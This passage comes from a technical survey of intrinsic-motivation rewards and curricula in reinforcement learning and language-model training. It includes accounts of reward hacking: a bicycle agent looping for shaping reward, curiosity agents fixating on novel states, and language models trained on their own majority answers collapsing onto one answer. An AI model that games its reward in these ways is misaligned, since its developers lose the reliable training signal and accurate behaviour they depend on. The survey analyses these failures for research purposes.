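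RND removed this exploit but had other problems. Once its agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The bonus also did little for long-term planning. Finishing the first level requires saving two keys for the last two doors, but opening nearer doors earns reward immediately, and the agent only rarely stumbled on the better plan. The bonus can also fade too soon. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the predictor eventually generalises so well that the bonus disappears, and that the method needs a suitable random target to begin with.

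Researchers have kept working on the noise problem. One approach estimates how random each outcome is and subtracts that estimate from the prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in a small grid world where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. The noise made an ordinary curious agent visit far fewer states but barely affected the corrected agent.

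That success did not carry over to a later test by Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, who still call exploration among noisy televisions an open problem. They modified a task in which a car moves through a valley, adding a control that freezes the car and shows random numbers instead of its position and speed. They then measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited:

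| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, using features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus estimated randomness | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The last row is Hou and colleagues' method, which rewards learning progress instead of error. Its coverage fell least when noise was added, but without noise it covered less than several of its rivals. These are averages over only five runs, from a team comparing its own method with others, so small differences mean little. The drop for RND is still informative. Its fixed target always gives the same output for the same observation, but a stream of random observations keeps giving the predictor new inputs to learn. *Exploration by Random Distribution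 Distillation* (2025) addresses another flaw in RND, the inconsistency of its bonus, by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution so that statistics of the error show how the bonus will shrink.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Better measures of novelty make exploits harder to find. Another approach is to limit the bonus's effect on the final policy, whatever the bonus measures.

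The need for this predates curious agents. In a well-known case from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop. Each lap included some progress, and nothing penalised the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that prevents this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, for example an estimate of how close it is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives

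F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Moving to a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and leaving it costs the same amount again. Ignoring discounting, a loop through states with potentials 0, 1 and 2 earns +1, +1 and then −2, which adds up to zero.

The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged is short. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

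(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Every term except the first −Φ(s₀) cancels with its neighbour, and the final leftover term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. (If episodes end, the final state needs a potential of zero.) Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment.

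The shaped reward keeps the policies in the same order as the task reward, so it meets Skalse and colleagues' condition for a safe proxy. The method therefore assumes that the task reward is correct. If the task reward has a loophole, the shaped reward has it too, and the agent may find it sooner.

An ordinary novelty bonus does not have this form, because the agent keeps the bonus after leaving the state that gave it. With novelty as the potential, the bonuses would still cancel as novelty changed, provided that leaving a state subtracted exactly what entering it added. But an agent that discovered 20 rooms would then end with the same total bonus as one that stayed where it started, so the guarantee removes any lasting reward for exploring. The bonus gives only a hint early in learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* makes this precise by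 showing that a learner that starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, train an exploring policy to maximise task reward plus the ordinary bonus, subject to the constraint that it earns as much task reward as the best possible policy would. Nobody knows that best value in advance, so they use a second policy, trained on task reward alone, as a stand-in. The exploring policy's reward at each step is (1 + α)e + i, where e is the task reward and i is the bonus. The algorithm raises α when the exploring policy earns less task reward than the stand-in, which gives the task reward more weight, and lowers α when it earns more, which gives the bonus more influence.

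Their test on 61 Atari games also shows that an unconstrained bonus helps little on average. They estimated the probability that one method outscores another on a game, where 0.5 means no difference. Adding the RND bonus to the task reward gave 0.49 against the task reward alone. The constrained version gave 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67. On the games where RND already helped, the constrained version's average was slightly higher than RND's, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. The constrained version also beat one that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule, so adjusting the weight to each game seems to matter.

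This design also assumes that the task reward is correct and that the stand-in is good enough to reveal a loss. It assumes the two policies stay similar too, because each learns partly from the other's experience. Early in a hard task, neither policy may have earned any reward, so there is no shortfall to correct and the constraint cannot stop the agent from watching a television. Chen and colleagues got less consistent gains when they replaced RND with another bonus.

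### Novelty bonuses for language models

A language model rewarded only for a correct final answer also has a sparse reward, and several groups have added novelty bonuses to this kind of training. Visit counts are hard to apply to language models. *CDE* (2025) describes an attempt to use hashing to group similar responses into cells and count the responses in each cell. Most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. The replacement method uses curiosity signals from the networks being trained. In a simplified linear setting, one of these signals is equivalent to a count bonus.

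In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note that a reasoning model without outside tools has no equivalent of the noisy television in its environment. The next state is the text so far plus the token the model chose, so nothing random follows a choice. The remaining problem is to estimate how often the model has been in a similar state, and they found a way to do this.

For this they train a separate copy of the language model to predict random lists. Each time the policy visits a state, the algorithm draws a new list of +1s and −1s for the copy to predict from the state. Its best guess is the average of all the lists drawn for that state, which gets closer to zero as the visits add up. After n visits, the mean squared entry of this average is 1/n. After 100 visits it is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1, the same as the simple count bonus. The copy makes similar predictions for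 similar texts, so the estimate also works for text that never recurs exactly.

The bonus for a whole answer is the square root of the sum of these values over its tokens. If every token counts as completely new, a 100-token answer earns √100 = 10 and a 400-token answer earns 20. Taking the square root at each token and then adding would give 100 and 400, a much stronger incentive to ramble. Longer answers still earn more, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a bonus on every token would encourage aimless exploration. They therefore keep only the highest bonuses, for example the top half, and only where several adjacent tokens all score highly. They also exclude material they judge irrelevant, such as program code in a mathematics task without tools. This last filter depends on people anticipating an exploit and adding that outside information to the reward by hand.

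They report that the method beat strong baselines on mathematics and on writing database queries. In both cases a reference answer still determined the task reward, so the result does not show that novelty could replace reference answers. The novelty bonus also matters more on some problems than on others. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the bonus is added on top but capped below 1. A wrong answer can then never outscore a correct one to the same problem. But if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, which happens most often on the hardest problems, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and training favours whichever wrong answer looks newest. That may lead to a solution, or only to stranger mistakes.

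## Learning progress and regret as guides to what an agent trains on

An agent rewarded for its prediction error can get stuck watching a noisy television, because its error there stays high. If it were instead rewarded for what researchers call *learning progress*, meaning a reduction in its error, it would gain nothing by watching.

The idea is central to Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, which *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) applies to subjects ranging from science to jokes. As *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) summarises the theory, an environment is interesting to an agent if the agent can still get better at compressing what it observes there. The agent therefore earns no reward for random static, which has no pattern to compress, or for a pattern it already knows, which it can't learn to compress any better.

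### Measuring progress in a robot

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, rewarded a physical robot for learning progress. The simplest measure of progress would subtract the robot's current average prediction error from its average error a little earlier. But they noticed that if the robot switches from something hard to predict to something easy, its error drops even though it has learned nothing, and the drop may be larger than any that comes from real learning. They expected a robot rewarded this way to seek out sudden switches between activities.

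Their robot therefore divides the situations it meets into regions, and each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The reward for acting in a region is

LP(t) = m(t − 15) − m(t),

where m(t) is the average of roughly the last 25 squared errors in that region, and t counts the robot's actions there. The reward is positive while the error is falling and negative while it is rising. On a baby's play mat, the robot spent its time first on situations that were easy to learn and then on harder ones, and it avoided those where it could learn nothing.

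If a region is pure noise, its errors fluctuate around a fixed level, so both averages have the same expected value and the expected reward is zero. Individual readings still vary. If each error is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a typical reading is about 0.1 above or below zero, and a robot that picks the highest reading from 100 such regions will find one at around 0.25. This is regressional Goodhart, because the robot has selected for luck. The lucky reading fades as new errors come in, so the robot won't stay in any one noisy region for long, but it could keep wandering among them if real progress elsewhere earns less reward than these lucky readings. This may be part of why the learning-progress reward of Hou and colleagues still lost some coverage when they added noise.

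### Forgetting and relearning

Learning progress runs out once there is nothing left to learn. In principle, a learner could get more reward by forgetting something and learning it again, depending on how the measure treats a rise in error. Suppose the error on some skill rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and then falls back to 0.2. Under the robot's measure, the learner loses 0.4 and then gains 0.4. These cancel for the same reason as in potential-based shaping, with the negative of the error as the potential. A measure that ignores rises would give a reward of 0.4 for every cycle, and one that uses the absolute change would give 0.8.

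A learner could also earn reward by forgetting and relearning if the measure leaves out the rise in error from forgetting. Oudeyer and colleagues describe an earlier system that compared the error on a situation just before and just after the agent experienced it. That measure would not penalize the agent for what it forgot between visits, but it would reward relearning. Their own robot adds errors after a long absence to the same list as the old ones, so the first progress readings on return are negative. They also preferred separate predictors for each region because a single predictor tends to forget.

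Forgetting is common. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) treats it as a basic property of learning that occurs even when the task never changes. Designers sometimes cause it deliberately. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) argues that repeated forgetting and relearning can improve a network, because relearning strengthens features that are useful under many conditions. But there seems to be no published report of a learner that earned learning progress by forgetting and relearning, so for now this is only a possibility.

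Many systems put little pressure on the policy to forget tasks, because they use learning progress only to choose what the agent trains on. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), for example, measures learning progress as the absolute change in an agent's success rate, so training returns to tasks the agent is forgetting. The agent's own reward still comes from completing tasks, so an ordinary training step does not reward it for bringing a task back by forgetting it.

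### Regret and its estimates

Another way to choose tasks is by how much the agent could still improve on them. The *regret* of a policy on a task is the best possible policy's return minus the policy's own return. Regret is zero on a task that the agent has mastered, and also on an impossible task, because even the best possible policy fails there.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to generate mazes. Randomly placed walls rarely produced interesting mazes, and a maze-builder rewarded for making the agent fail made the goal unreachable. Regret would avoid both problems, but computing it requires the best policy for every maze, which is harder to find than the policy the designers are trying to train.

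The PAIRED method estimates regret with a second agent. A builder network lays out a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The builder and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. If returns include a bonus for speed, the builder gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the mazes have to get harder.

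Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the builder and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible to the protagonist, the protagonist's policy has the smallest achievable worst-case regret. Training may not reach such an equilibrium. For example, if neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve a solvable maze, its estimated regret is zero and the builder gets no reward for proposing it.

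The protagonist did learn skills that transferred. On two hard, human-designed mazes that none of the agents had trained on, it succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. An agent trained against the failure-seeking builder succeeded in 10% and 0%, and one trained on random mazes never succeeded. These rates come from only ten trials for each of five training runs, but they still measure success directly, since each trial records whether the agent reached the goal.

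### What the regret estimates tracked

Later methods mostly generate random levels, give each one a score, and store the highest-scoring ones for repeated training. They estimate regret without a second agent, from the agent's own *value function*, a network that predicts future reward. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two most common estimates:

- **Positive value loss** averages, over the steps of an attempt, how far the outcome exceeded the value function's prediction, counting shortfalls as zero.
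- **Maximum Monte Carlo** takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the value function's prediction, averaged over the steps.

They compared these scores with *learnability*, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Learnability is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. One justification is that p measures how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much it could still improve.

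The test used a simulated robot that steers around obstacles using distance readings. Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because an agent that sees only part of its surroundings has trouble predicting how well it will do.

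As a result, the methods mostly stored levels the agent had already mastered. The table includes two of these methods, PLR and ACCEL. ACCEL also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
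| Stored by ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before selection by learnability | 69% | 0.01 |
| Selected by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The stored levels were hardly more learnable than random ones. The score was a poor proxy from the start, and its errors affected which levels were stored because the highest scorers were chosen. This failure didn't require an agent that games its curriculum.

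Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, regularly tries the current policy on thousands of random levels and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on a level. They evaluated it on 10,000 new solvable levels, focusing on those where each method did worst, and reran the agents on these levels so that bad luck in the first run would not count. In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success, but Sampling for Learnability did clearly better on the worst levels. It also did best on the worst levels in two grid-world tasks, and it beat the older methods when several robots had to navigate at once. The extra attempts require more computation, so in the single-robot task and one of the grid worlds, Rutherford and colleagues compensated by giving their method fewer training updates.

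Two further results suggest that the regret estimates were at fault. A version with a near-perfect measure of regret, which scored levels by 1 − p and considered only levels known to be solvable, did about as well as learnability in the single-robot task. An older method also improved when it used learnability as its score and kept the rest of its procedure. The exact formula mattered less than one might expect. Sampling evenly from all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than p(1 − p), but it still beat the older methods in both tasks where it was tested.

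### A task decided by a coin flip

Rutherford and colleagues tested only deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and they say their score is suitable only for such tasks. If a fair coin decides whether the agent succeeds, for example, the agent has nothing to learn. But p stays at 0.5 however long the agent trains, so the task keeps the maximum learnability of 0.25.

The table compares this task with others. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The third column gives a common estimate of regret, the best return so far minus the average return.

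| Task | Learnability | True regret | Best so far minus average | Expected learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solved half the time and improving | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | positive |
| Solvable, but too hard for now | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability and the regret estimate cannot distinguish the coin flip from the task where the agent is improving. PAIRED's estimate has the same weakness. If each agent wins half its coin flips and the antagonist gets four attempts, the best of those attempts is a win about 94% of the time. The estimated regret is then about 0.44, although the true regret is zero.

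Learning progress does distinguish them, because it compares success rates at different times. It does so less reliably when a system uses the absolute change, as OMNI does. The measured success rate on a coin flip drifts up and down by chance, and an absolute value counts every drift as progress. Heavier averaging reduces this effect but makes the measure slower to detect real learning.

Like the noisy television, tasks with random outcomes become a bigger problem as training succeeds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 coding problems have automatic tests that pass or fail at random. Early on, another 480 are at the edge of the model's ability, so the random ones make up 4% of the problems that look useful to train on. Once the model has mastered all but 30 of those 480, the random ones make up 40%. Training on them has no systematic effect, but it wastes computation and adds noise, because each update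 favours whichever answers happened to pass.

### Curricula over fixed sets of problems

In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) applied learnability to language models, training models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on existing mathematics problems. At each step, their method LILO draws about four times as many problems as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a problem. Known answers determine both the success rates and the reward, so only the choice of problems is adaptive.

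Foster and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for this choice. Under some simplifying assumptions, the expected improvement from one small training step is at most c × p(1 − p), where c depends on how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Low learnability therefore guarantees little improvement, but improvement can also be small when learnability is high. On a coin flip, for example, the limit is at its highest but the true improvement is zero.

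| Training algorithm | Problems | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | competition mathematics | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO | grade-school mathematics | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO | competition mathematics | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO | grade-school mathematics | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO | mixed mathematics | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

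The last column compares how many steps each version needed to reach the best accuracy of training without LILO. The reduction in training time can be smaller than the reduction in steps. With PPO, the extra attempts lengthened each step from about 220 to 280 seconds, so 2.5 times fewer steps means roughly half the time. VinePPO already draws many attempts per problem, so the added time was negligible.

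The gains are modest but consistent, and they hold on a test set that the curriculum never used. On grade-school mathematics, however, VinePPO approached 95% accuracy on its training problems but stayed below 56% on that test set. Learnable problems became harder to find as training went on, and even highly learnable ones didn't always improve test performance, which Foster and colleagues attribute partly to this gap between training and test accuracy. A success rate on training problems cannot show whether the model has learned a method or memorised the answers.

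### Language models as judges of what is worth learning

A task can be learnable but pointless, as when an agent that can collect five pieces of wood makes progress on collecting six, then seven, and so on. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues argue that every hand-made formula for interestingness leads to some problem like this. OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given a list of what the agent already does well. It then multiplies the learning-progress weight of every task judged boring by 0.001.

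They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game of gathering and crafting. It had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that repeated them with different quantities, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. With learning progress alone, the agent learned a median of 55 tasks, including 9 of the 15 interesting ones. With the language model's judgements added, it learned 82, including 14 interesting ones. With tasks chosen at random, it learned only 4. In a separate test in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4 also invented the tasks, the agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 for learning progress. But the agents in that test faced different tasks, so part of the difference may come from GPT-4 proposing easier ones.

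The Crafter result is good evidence that the judgements helped, since Zhang and colleagues measured success in the game and counted the boring tasks too. It is weaker evidence that a language model can recognise, in general, what is worth learning. The experimenters had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were easy to spot because they were repeats in the main test and combinations or rewordings of other tasks in two other tests.

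The language model's judgement is also a score, and Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to show flaws once a system optimises against it, for example when a task generator is trained to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting. They propose correcting the judge with further human feedback. In the Crafter experiment, the judge only sorted a fixed list of tasks, so the search had little chance to find its mistakes. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), puts somewhat more pressure on the judge, because one model call writes a new task and another compares it with similar earlier tasks and decides whether it is interesting enough to keep. The judge adds information from human writing that a record of successes and failures does not contain, such as the fact that collecting six pieces of wood is much like collecting five.

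More recent work uses language models to predict learning progress. Measuring progress on every goal takes many attempts, so the agent in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) learns to predict its own success rate, using similarities between goals to estimate it for goals it has rarely tried. Of the methods the paper tested, only this one mastered all of a large and changing set of goals. Errors in these predictions can be hard to detect, because an agent that wrongly expects no progress on a goal may rarely try it and so rarely get the data that would correct the prediction.

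Even an accurate measure of learning progress doesn't account for how a task could help the agent learn later ones. In the table above, every measure the agent can compute gives zero to the solvable task that is too hard for now, and none gives extra credit to an easier task that would prepare the agent for it. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) combine measured progress with a language model's estimates of how much each task would help with later ones and whether practising it now is likely to work. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a game similar to Crafter. When the aim was to do well on all the goals, the benefit depended on how the agent transferred skills between tasks. Some agents learned only modestly faster, while others made larger gains that lasted to the end of training.

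## Agreement with the model's own majority answer

When a mathematics problem has no known answer, a language model can be trained on its own most common answer, because that answer is right more often than a single attempt. A reward based on this answer is called a *majority-vote reward*.

Two groups developed the method at about the same time. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applied it to the same questions that the model would then be tested on. Shafayat and colleagues applied it mainly to separate training problems and called it Self-Rewarded Training. The basic loop is:

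1. Draw a small batch of problems and have the current model attempt each one n times.
2. Extract the final answer from every attempt that has a readable one.
3. Take the most common answer to each problem as its pseudo-label.
4. Give a reward of 1 to attempts that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
5. Update the model once, so that above-average attempts become more likely, and start again with the updated model.

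Suppose 12 of 32 attempts give the answer 42, and no other answer is as common. Those 12 attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average reward is 12/32 = 0.375. Each attempt that answered 42 is 0.625 above the average, and each of the others is 0.375 below it. The update therefore makes 42 more likely, and if 42 is wrong, no step in the training loop can detect the error. Taking the vote adds almost no computation, because training with known answers usually draws 16 to 64 attempts per problem anyway.

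### The rise and the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on three sets of problems, with 32 attempts per problem. They measured accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems. When the training set was 12,000 problems from the standard MATH collection or 919 from past AIME contests, the model's best accuracy matched that of training with known answers, within statistical uncertainty.

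The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy again rose about as fast as in training with known answers, but it peaked after around 400–600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with known answers eventually reached. Then the self-assigned reward jumped towards its maximum, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, and accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random text before its near-identical final answers. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse, so the problem was not specific to DAPO. A small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop training.

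A model can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question, but this doesn't explain when the collapse starts or why some models never improve. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics. A general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. In experiments by He and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed by step 40, while most of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a small model already trained on another model's reasoning.

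### Why training on the vote sharpens the model

He and colleagues worked out what the reward does to a single problem. Let π be the policy, π_k the model at step k, and r(y) the reward for output y. A full optimisation step finds the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_k),

where β determines how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the current model. The solution is a known result: multiply each output's old probability by e^(r(y)/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under the majority-vote reward, every output with the majority answer gets the factor e^(1/β) and every other output gets the factor 1. If the majority answer had a total probability of p, its new probability is

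p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each full step multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). The table uses β = 1 and shows the majority answer starting at a share of 0.40 and a second answer starting at 0.30.

| Full steps | Majority answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. Accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 30% to 3% if the second answer is right.

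The theorem of He and colleagues extends this to real training, where each update goes only part of the way to the optimum. It states that the majority share converges to 1, with the remaining error eventually shrinking by a roughly constant factor per step. It needs two assumptions:

- **Stable majority:** the most common answer to a problem stays the same throughout training.
- **Real progress:** every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that step's optimum.

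The derivation also uses the current model as the reference at every step. If the penalty measured the distance from the starting model instead, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. But that limit only matters when β is large. Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001, which is far too weak to limit the share.

He and colleagues checked the theorem's assumptions by training on one problem at a time with 1,024 attempts per step. On all four problems, the majority answer stayed the same and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. These conditions favour the theorem, because the leading answer can be identified reliably from 1,024 attempts. With the 8 attempts per problem used in most of their experiments, an answer with a 10% share would often lose the vote by chance. According to an earlier proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), the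 leading answer's probability also converges to 1, which results in reward hacking whenever that answer is wrong.

Sampling more attempts makes the majority answer more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) separates the chance that a limited sample misses the model's preferred answer from the chance that the preferred answer is itself wrong. If a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority answer is wrong about 12% of the time with 33 attempts and about 1% of the time with 129. If the model gives the right one only 40% of the time, those error rates are about 88% and 99%. The two cases generally can't be distinguished without outside supervision.

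### Sharpening explains the rise better than the collapse

Suppose a model trains on 100 problems. On 60 of them, its majority answer is right and makes up 50% of its attempts. On the other 40, its majority answer is wrong, and the right answer makes up 20% of its attempts. A single attempt is then right 38% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2). After complete sharpening, the model always gives its original majority answer. Its accuracy rises to 60%, but it hasn't learned the right answer to any of the 40 problems on which its majority answer was wrong.

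This explains the early gains, and it suggests that training can't raise accuracy above that of the starting model's majority vote. *TTRL* reports results above that limit, which is possible because the problems share one network, so training on one problem can change the majority answer to another.

The collapse is harder to explain this way. He et al. attribute it to sharpening on problems where the model's confidence and correctness don't match. But under the theorem, a wrong majority answer stays wrong, so accuracy in the example levels off at 60% and each problem keeps its own answer. If a collapsed model gives nearly the same answer to everything, the majority answers to many problems must have changed, which the stable-majority assumption rules out. The single-problem account is therefore missing something that links the problems to each other.

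### Fewer problems, no collapse

Whether training collapsed depended heavily on the number of training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general-purpose model, on random subsets of DAPO containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 problems, for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and the runs with 512 always did.

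Because the number of steps was fixed, the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about 38 times in the set of 512, so repeating problems can't cause the collapse. He and colleagues suggest that a small set leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorises answers to a few problems and otherwise changes little. The KL divergence fits this, since it reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Training directly on a 40-problem test set was also stable and improved accuracy on a different contest as well.

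To make the labels as bad as possible, they then drew 64 answers per problem from the starting model and kept 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the answers. One or two of the pseudo-labels were right in a few early training steps, but none were after step 100. Accuracy on two separate competition sets still improved.

Their explanation is that sharpening carries over to other problems, including ones where the model's preferred answer is right. In a related experiment with a confidence-based reward, they trained the model on single problems where the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. The explanation is plausible, but the result also makes early gains weaker evidence that the vote supplies correct information. Earlier work found that even random rewards can improve some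 base models, and part of an early gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

### Why many problems collapse together

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. The model consists of N yes-or-no problems. The policy's answer to problem i depends on a number zᵢ, the log-odds of "yes", so the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)). Each of these numbers has two parts:

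zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The part uᵢ is specific to problem i, while v is shared by all the problems. In a language model, v could be a bias toward a particular number or answer format. The coupling λ measures how strongly v affects each answer.

With three attempts per problem, the majority-vote reward changes zᵢ on average in proportion to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

F is zero when the policy is evenly split. Otherwise, it pushes the policy towards whichever answer is ahead. The push peaks at F* ≈ 0.096, where z ≈ 1.32 and p ≈ 79%, then fades as the policy becomes certain.

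If half the problems lean towards "yes" with z = 0.5 and half towards "no" with z = −0.5, their pushes on v cancel. If chance then shifts every zᵢ up by 0.1, the "yes" problems move to 0.6 and push upwards with a strength of 0.067, while the "no" problems move to −0.4 and push downwards with a strength of only 0.047. The net push is upwards, so the shift grows. If the model is more confident and the problems start at 2 and −2, the same shift produces a push of 0.076 upwards and 0.084 downwards, so the shift shrinks. A shared bias therefore grows only while the model is still undecided on enough problems.

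Whether the shared bias v takes over depends on how long the problems stay undecided. In one pass through the data, only problem i updates uᵢ, while all N problems update v. Per training step, each problem therefore sharpens at a rate proportional to 1/N, while the shared bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. Adding problems gives the bias more time to grow before the individual answers are settled. If it grows enough, it flips the answers to problems that leaned the other way.

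The critical number of problems is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

where a is the initial confidence, meaning the starting size of each |zᵢ|, and δ is the size of the random shift that starts the process. In practice δ is hard to know, so Ding ran simulations and found that the transition occurred when λ²N ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6. That critical amplification replaces the numerator. With a coupling of 0.2, the formula gives:

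| Initial confidence a | Share of the preferred answer | ln[F*/F(a)] | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.514 | about 126 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.057 | about 1,130 |
| above 1.32 | above 79% | – | no collapse at any size |

For example, the first row is 2.6 / (0.04 × 0.514) ≈ 126. These values are estimates, since the critical amplification ranged from 2.1 to 3.6 across Ding's simulations, and the transition was nearer 100 in the simulations with a coupling of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5. The value of 126 is close to the size of He and colleagues' largest stable set, but this is a coincidence, because nobody has measured the coupling in their language model.

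Other features of the simulations agreed with the theory. Increasing the batch size 16-fold only about doubled the critical number. No answers flipped in populations that started with confidence above 1.32, even with ten times more training.

### Tests in a small Transformer

A real network has many shared parameters, so Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its task was to classify whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly on correct labels, then on its own majority answers.

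The ordinary version of the network reproduced the effect of dataset size. In one condition, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Making the starting network less certain caused more runs to collapse.

Ding used a second version to test whether the shared direction caused the collapse. This version processed each input twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other. The subtraction removes the shared direction because it cancels any change that pushes every answer the same way. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed. Ding then put a shared bias back in, and at the two strongest settings 335 of 336 runs collapsed. In this network at least, the shared direction was necessary for the collapse and, when strong enough, almost always sufficient.

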